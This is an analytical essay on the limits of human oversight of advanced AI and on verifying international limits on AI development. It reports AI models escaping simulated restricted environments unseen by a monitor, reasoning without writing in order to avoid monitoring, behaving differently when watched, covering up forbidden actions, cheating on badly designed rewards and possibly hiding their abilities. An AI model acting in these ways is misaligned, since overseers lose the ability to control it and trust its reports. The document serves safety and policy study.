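They scored each method by the share of the gap it closed. Say the weak teacher gets 60% of questions right, and the strong student would get 90% if it trained on correct answers. A student that gets 81% after training on the teacher's answers has closed 70% of the gap. On language tasks, the best method brought GPT-4 close to the level of GPT-3.5, well above its teacher. It did much worse at judging which chatbot answers people would prefer, which is closer to what real oversight requires. Rost, who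 doubts that people could hold a superintelligence to account, accepts that weaker supervisors can partly oversee stronger models.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen and colleagues, April 2026) describes the Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents outdid two human researchers. The experiment was an attempt to automate the search for better versions of this method. People had the correct answers and could score every attempt, so they could tell that the agents' solutions were better than their own.

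Human overseers of a superintelligence would not have that answer key. Researchers can hide the correct answers from a weak teacher and look them up afterwards, but nobody can look up the answer to a question beyond all human knowledge. The student models also had no apparent motive to conceal what they knew. The experiments are good evidence that a weak teacher's mistakes need not limit a cooperative student, but they provide little evidence about an uncooperative one.

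### Reading a model's reasoning

Developers examine models' reasoning as well as their finished work. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a "chain of thought" that another model can read for signs of trouble. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called this a promising but possibly fragile opportunity, since developers' training choices could make the text less informative.

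In early 2026, the outlook for human oversight of more capable systems was fairly good. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March, argued that this weakness is useful because a model that cannot control its written reasoning will struggle to keep anything out of it.

In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned that people might find it harder to audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported in December on AISI's tests of frontier models since that warning. Many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected.

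The clearest change was in how much models can do without writing anything down. Earlier models could solve mathematics problems without written working only if the problems would take a strong student up to about six minutes. GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Newer models were also better at leaving specified things out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. This doesn't show how often they leave things out unasked.

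AISI also told models to try to escape from simulated restricted environments while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the least protected environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm at more than three times the rate of any earlier model. That comparison excludes the nearly two-thirds of runs in which Mythos refused to try, and AISI tested a version without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught almost all the most complicated escapes. 凤凰网 reports that monitoring was still useful, but that AISI saw no sign the trend would reverse by itself.

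OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing, as do models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what it writes. Both abilities only imperfectly indicate how well a monitor would work. But the ability to reason without writing seems to come with the improvements developers most want, so competition alone would increase it.

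The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning carries information about its answer. This improved monitoring in all three models tested, whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. The reward does not depend on a monitor's verdict, so it avoids directly training the model to produce reasoning that a monitor would approve. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a frontier model, where a developer would also have to decide whether to accept any loss of performance.

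Long projects still seem to need written reasoning. Forty minutes is short compared with the tasks of 16 hours or more that METR found Claude Mythos Preview could complete. The comparison is rough because the two measures cover different kinds of work, but an agent that works for days probably has to write down much of its plan. Monitors are likely to lose the ability to follow brief decisions first.

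### Looking inside the model

If models write down less of their thinking, overseers can try to read it from the activity inside the network. Researchers once hoped to do this completely, by breaking a model into understandable parts and describing how those parts work together. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's team has moved away from that goal, towards work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.

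One of Anthropic's reasons is that reading models' outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models improve. Another is that its models have already misbehaved, including by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Investigating such cases involves finding out what the model was "thinking" when it acted, much as a court considers whether a defendant meant to cause harm. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are proving practical, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on them. Lindsey adds that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

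A tool that explains only part of what a model is doing can still be valuable to a regulator, for example by showing that the model recognised a test. But a tool that finds deception nine times in ten cannot show that a particular model has no hidden aims, which is what a government would most want to check before letting the model build its successor. This will be harder to establish in the near future because researchers have moved away from trying to understand models completely.

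### The argument from computability

Some researchers argue that no future tool could fill this gap, because the obstacle is mathematical. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, build on Alan Turing's proof that no program can work out, for every possible program and input, whether that program will eventually finish or run for ever. This is called the halting problem. Their argument goes as follows:

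1. Suppose there were a perfect checker that could say of any program whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program at all, and write a second one that runs the first and, if the first ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The second program is harmful exactly when the first one finishes.
4. The checker could therefore solve the halting problem by examining the second program. Turing proved that to be impossible, so there can be no perfect checker.

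This proof is correct, but it concerns a checker that must handle every possible program. Alfonseca and colleagues apply it to a superintelligence by assuming that such a system could run any program, so judging the system would mean judging every program.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge rejected that step in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It pointed out that people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Likewise, it argued, engineers work with particular programs and can write them to be easy to check. They could also build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary. Fox challenges the mathematics itself, arguing that the standard theorem behind such results does not in general settle whether someone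 can decide if a machine is contained or moral.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, agree that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but propose building AI from parts and operations that engineers have already proved safe. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of computation for each input, so it always finishes. Someone could in principle test it on every possible input, but this is impractical because an input of only 300 bits, about 38 characters of text, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

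Melo and colleagues' more practical suggestion is a filter. A second program judges each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default answer. This guarantees that the result satisfies the judge, but they admit that writing the judge is the main obstacle. A judge that looks at one output at a time might also approve a series of individually harmless steps that together cause harm.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the reply about checkable programs. They note that engineers can formally verify only restricted kinds of software, such as train scheduling, and argue that a machine able to help with epidemics or poverty could not be so restricted. This practical objection is more persuasive than the theorem, because nobody knows how to build anything comparable to today's frontier models from verified parts. Formal verification is better suited to the software around a model.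 Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* says that language models are making such verification feasible on a much larger scale, which could help engineers prove that an approval system or a sealed test environment works as specified.

A regulator also doesn't need the perfect checker that the theorem rules out, one that stops every harmful program and allows every harmless one. A cautious checker, which is possible despite the halting problem, could refuse any program it failed to prove safe within an hour. It would reject many harmless programs, perhaps so many that it would be useless. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that an approximate method might make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero.

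### A threshold or a gradual decline

The theorem does not depend on whether a system exceeds human level. It also applies to a laptop, which can run any program that fits in its memory, and people have used laptops for decades without a perfect checker. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, an earlier version of the same paper, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) granted that people trust ordinary software without proof. They doubted only that the same practical confidence would extend to a superintelligence.

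The experiments do not suggest that human level is the limit of oversight either. Monitoring has been getting harder even though models still fail some research tasks that experienced people can complete. In formal mathematics, oversight has continued to work even after AI found proofs that human experts could not. The premise that people cannot oversee a system far more capable than themselves is false as a general rule, but it may be true of the tasks that matter most.

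The evidence for a gradual decline is weaker than the evidence against a single threshold. Engels and colleagues fitted smooth curves to their games, which would hide a sudden drop. A deceptively aligned system could also cause a sudden drop, because its overseers' success rate would look high until the system became able to evade them. This possibility is harder to dismiss because AISI found, as 凤凰网 also reports, that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored.

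Several kinds of oversight could also fail together, because auditors, monitors and accident investigators all use a model's written reasoning. If that reasoning stopped being informative, they would all lose evidence at once. This is an example of Rost's worry about checks that share a single foundation. Oversight that combines written reasoning with internal activity, records of actions and tests in the physical world should decline less abruptly, because a system would have to defeat all of them.

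A government could restrict a superhuman system to tasks whose results people can check, but people can check only some of the results of AI research. They can time a new training method to see whether it is faster, but they have no comparable test for whether the model it produces shares the aims of the people who asked for it. Automated research could therefore speed up and pass every easy check while people remained unable to answer the most important question, whether the resulting models share their aims.

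## Whether limits on AI development can be verified and enforced

If people cannot tell whether a model built by automated research shares their aims, they can still try to limit how much of that research anyone does. Inspectors would mostly check buildings, chips and staff, which is easier than judging the aims of a model more capable than they are. But the parties they inspect would be rivals, and each might gain a great deal by cheating.

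### What inspections change in a race

Suppose two countries, A and B, must each decide whether to pause AI development or race ahead. The numbers below are invented scores for each outcome, with A's score first.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A scores 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A scores 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. A does better by racing either way, and so does B. Promising to pause doesn't change these scores, so both race and score 1, although they would each score 3 if both paused.

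Inspections do change them. Suppose each country resumes racing as soon as it catches the other cheating, and has a chance p of catching it in time. A cheater scores 4 if it escapes notice and 1 if it is caught, for an average of

4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p

This is less than 3 whenever p is above one-third, so cheating would still be a bad bet even if inspectors missed 60% of violations. If the prize for racing alone were 10 instead of 4, p would have to exceed seven-ninths, or about 78%. A faster take-off also lowers p, because equally good inspectors have less time to catch a cheater before it wins.

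Both governments would also have less reason to race alone if they expected to lose control of what they built. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fear in *Superintelligence Strategy* that officials will accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative is falling behind. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk of igniting the atmosphere. Convincing evidence of danger could therefore help secure an agreement as much as better inspections could.

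### Why inspectors would count chips

Most proposals for checking compliance rely on tracking computing power, because it is the hardest ingredient of AI to hide. Researchers can carry an algorithm in their heads, and anyone can copy data. But a handful of companies design the most advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Developers put thousands of these chips in large buildings that use a lot of electricity.

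*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. It leaves out smaller activities because checking them would require more precise methods and could mean inspecting modest computer clusters or even consumer devices. Leaving them out protects privacy, but it also means that most of the paper's methods would miss a dangerous project that needed only a few hundred chips.

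Inspectors would have to establish four things:

- Developers produced their declared models and outputs in the way they claim.
- Those models have the properties that the rules require, such as passing a safety test.
- Known data centres are not also doing undeclared work.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large collection of chips scattered across many sites.

A cheater would look for the weakest of these checks. If inspectors had a 90% chance of finding a hidden data centre but only a 20% chance of noticing undeclared work in a known one, a cheater would use the known one. The chance of detection would then be 20%, too low to deter cheating even in the easier version of the race above.

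### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of checking, each of which could in principle cover all four points.

| Method | How it would work | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record what they run, for confidential analysis | Some versions are already common, for cybersecurity | Designs that both sides trust, and possibly new chips |
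| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | A method that could suit existing chips | Suitable taps, analysis software and jointly secured computers |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare declared work with physical signs of activity | A method that could suit existing chips | Sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and tests for faked records |
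| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Precedents, and little need for new technology | Evidence that they would work against a determined state |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Precedents | A reliable way to detect lies |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Active agencies | Evidence that other countries could check |

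The method based on power meters needs several checks to work together. A data centre's operator declares every job it has run and stores records of each. Inspectors choose some stages of a training run at random and repeat them on a computer that both sides have secured. If the results match, the declared job was probably real. The inspectors then use the meters to estimate how much computing the whole site did. If all 10,000 of a site's chips were busy but the declared jobs needed only 8,500, the operator has to explain what the other 1,500 were doing.

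Inspectors also have to verify compliance without learning the developer's secrets, or no company would let them in. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could examine the code on site and report only whether the facility had complied. Both countries in an agreement would have to trust that system, which could be difficult if one of them had built it.

After a literature review and 18 interviews with experts, Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every practical problem they identified. But they expect that cheats could get around the methods based on chips, taps and sensors until engineers make substantial progress. An agreement signed soon would have to rely mainly on whistleblowers, interviews and spies. These methods work because a large AI project employs many people, any of whom might talk. Automated research would weaken them, since a company that needed only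 twenty trusted staff would have far fewer potential informants.

After inspectors find a violation, someone still has to stop it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, responds to apparent violations mainly by referring them to the UN Security Council. Manufacturers could build AI chips that block forbidden computations, which would enforce some rules directly. But whoever controlled that mechanism could also disable another country's computers, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

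### How compute thresholds wear away

A limit on the size of a training run works only while dangerous models need large runs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ operations to identify frontier models, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article. A law with that threshold could therefore fail to cover some of the most capable models.

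Better algorithms also make compute thresholds less effective over time, perhaps faster than the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cited would suggest. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a given model takes one-sixth of the original compute after a year and one thirty-sixth after two. According to Epoch AI, such estimates come from comparing improvements in frontier models with the compute used to train them.

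The table applies this to a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today, using the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assumed for Nvidia's H100 chips in their draft treaty.

| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | H100s needed if efficiency only triples each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 12,400 | 12,400 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2,100 | 4,100 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 350 | 1,400 |
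| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 58 | 460 |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10²² | 10 | 150 |

After two years, the project would be too small for most of the methods that Baker and colleagues describe. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so the 12,400 needed at first would draw nearly nine megawatts before cooling. The 350 needed after two years would draw about a quarter of a megawatt, no more than many commercial buildings. After four years, the sixteen H100s that the draft treaty would let anyone keep unmonitored could complete the project in less than two months.

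Lowering the threshold gains some time. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has called since June for large developers' legal duties to begin at 10²⁵ operations. If progress is sixfold a year, that tenfold reduction from 10²⁶ would offset about 15 months of it. The draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ would offset about two years and seven months.

The rate of efficiency gains could change under an agreement. Some past gains depended on researchers having ever more compute for experiments, so a halt might slow further gains, while automated research might speed them up. The table also concerns a fixed level of capability. A developer with more chips could use the same algorithms to build a more capable system, so compute would still affect who led even after many others could reach today's frontier.

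backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, called Kaplan's disclosure bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would let researchers publish new algorithms, on the assumption that governments monitored every cluster large enough to exploit them. One reply pointed out that "most" Claude models leaves room for the strongest to have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Another thought covert projects would be easier than Plan A had assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Both replies are reasonable, and together they suggest that compute limits are more useful for a pause of a few years than for one of several decades.

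### Limiting what models can do

A government could avoid this problem by limiting capability itself. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that developers compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later training turns it into a useful assistant. Each company could promise not to go below a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who was unsure that pretraining loss was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone, because it reflects gains in efficiency.

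Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, but objects that it leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. OpenAI's models show the problem. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, as 凤凰网 reports them.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
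| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that forbade a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

Companies could also make their loss look worse with almost no downside, for example by changing how training ends. Customers would not notice, because they do not pay for a low loss. Kaplan also worries that a limit on loss would push companies to use smaller models and much more reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's tests of four related models, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less. This evidence is weak because the best-behaved model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested.

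Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with tests of finished models, including whether they can evade monitoring. A company would find it harder to fake a low score on a broad set of tests, because it would have to lie or sell a worse product. That protection is weaker for models the company never sells. In November, according to 凤凰网, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on its index, while its best public model scored 179.4. Outside evaluators would need access to the internal model and to the staff using it, because the staff would notice if the model was much better at their work than they would expect from its test scores.

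Tests of finished models also come late, because a model found to be over the limit already exists and could be stolen. A sufficiently capable model might hide its abilities from both its developer and the inspectors.

### Limiting automated research

Kaplan expects that a company could eventually stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10²⁶ operations. But he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all require it. A government could therefore limit the total compute a company uses to improve its models, however the company divides it into runs.

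Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explain how auditors could check such a limit:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the person or AI agent that started it, the code and data it used, and any further jobs it launched.
2. People and AI systems sort the jobs into those that could improve capabilities and those that could not.
3. The company publishes the share of compute going to each use, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as not improving capabilities.
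4. An outside auditor checks the figures against the logs.

In one illustration, a company that uses 66% of its compute to improve AI capabilities cuts that share to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. It can keep earning money during a slowdown, so it has less reason to cheat than it would under a total halt.

Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version of the audit could withstand serious evasion. A company might rent undeclared chips elsewhere or label capabilities work as safety research. They estimate that stronger auditing could reduce the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 6,000. If training became six times more efficient over a year, those 6,000 chips could then train the equivalent of today's 10²⁶-operation model in about a month. The audit could still slow a company down substantially, but it could not rule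 out one secret training run.

A limit on how much research AI may do without people would be harder to audit. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how companies allocate compute. The first two measures would help show whether a take-off had begun. If they became legal limits, companies could easily appear to comply, since a log can show that an engineer approved a change but not whether the engineer understood it.

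At large companies that already admit evaluators, a limit on research compute would probably last longer than a limit on the size of each training run, and it would slow the feedback loop that drives a take-off. It would not affect projects that inspectors did not know about, so governments would still have to track chips to find them.

### Whether companies may slow down together

American companies that agreed to limit their own progress could be breaking antitrust law. It forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, because such agreements usually raise prices or deprive customers of better products. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement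 on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

In November, the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* whether companies that agree to slow AI development should be exempt from antitrust law. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could protect a cartel that used safety as an excuse, especially if companies decided for themselves how much to slow down. Regulators could tell companies which information they may share, but this guidance would not prevent private lawsuits.

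A company can avoid the antitrust problem by acting alone. 凤凰网 reports, for example, that Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Pachocki's proposal might carry less legal risk if each company adopted a limit independently, because American courts do not treat similar behaviour alone as proof of an agreement. But a company that slows down without assurances from its rivals is in the same position as the country that pauses while the other races. A law that imposed the same limit on every company would remove most of the antitrust risk, since they would be obeying the government instead of a private agreement.

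### Models that anyone can download

The best downloadable models, which are Chinese, are only months behind those of the leading companies. If the leading companies alone stopped, anyone could soon download a model about as capable as their latest. A limit on frontier developers would therefore delay AI progress by only months, unless it also covered the companies that release their models openly.

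Nobody can recall a model after its release. Inspectors can look for a data centre, but they cannot find every copy of a file, and running a model for a few users takes far fewer chips than training it. Baker and colleagues think only two of their six methods, chip features and network taps, might cover small-scale use of a frontier model. An agreement would therefore have to apply before a developer published a dangerous model. But somebody could still steal the model and publish it, so security at AI companies is part of enforcement.

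### Deterrence by sabotage

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, think that rival states will restrain each other even without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that races for superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it succeeds or loses control. The rivals therefore have a reason to disable the project first, and a state that expects this has less reason to start one.

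Under one proposal, a state could respond to another country's AI project with increasingly severe measures. It might start by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often. If that did not work, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply over the internet, and finally bomb the data centre. Burying a data centre would offer some protection, but construction would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The threat of attack could also persuade states to accept inspections, because a country that proved its data centre was harmless would be less likely to have it attacked.

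In the race example, sabotage could leave a cheater who is caught with 0 instead of 1. Cheating would then average 4(1 − p), and it would stop being worthwhile once p, the chance of being caught, exceeded one-quarter instead of one-third. The threat of sabotage therefore helps deter cheating, but a state still has to discover the project in time.

A state that threatens to attack a rival's AI projects also has to decide what counts as a reason to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues are most concerned about fully autonomous AI research, but companies are moving towards it gradually. One rival might object once AI did half of a company's research with little supervision, another only at 90%, and neither could easily measure the share from abroad. If the two sides had different thresholds, one could provoke an attack without realising it. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend agreeing on thresholds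 and responses beforehand, but acknowledge that this is a political problem with no neat technical solution.

Research is also easier to hide than a missile silo. Destroying a data centre does not destroy the algorithms developed there or copies of the models stored elsewhere. If efficiency keeps rising sixfold a year, a project that now needs a huge site could move to one too small to detect by satellite. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence would prevent a race if it worked, but doubts that it would stop every important advance.

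The same paper warns that better cyber defences could make deterrence more dangerous. If states could no longer disable a project by hacking or other sabotage, they could threaten it only with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think such strikes would probably be unnecessary, and want data centres built far from cities in case they are wrong. But the two countries most likely to build a superintelligence have nuclear weapons, and neither could be sure the other would treat a strike on its most valuable industry as limited.

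Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, which makes it easier to disguise sabotage as a fault. But a victim that never learns of the attack will not be deterred from starting another run. A government that expects sabotage might also blame a rival for a genuine fault and retaliate.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China began to address the risk of such misunderstandings in 2026. After a summit in September, they announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". President Trump uses the phrase for AI in general, so the talks, called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", are not necessarily about systems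 that far exceed human abilities. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that neither government had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would have to tell the other.

After Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. It would be very hard to verify, because an attack looks the same from outside whether an officer considered the AI's advice for an hour or approved it in a second.

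Neither agreement limits AI development in either country. In the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in other countries. Bessent said China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own industry, which he thought was many years behind. Export controls may preserve the American lead for now. But if China starts making all its own chips, inspectors will no longer be able to count them by asking Nvidia and TSMC, and a future agreement will depend on access to Chinese factories.

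Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs appear to be the main issue they have left to settle.
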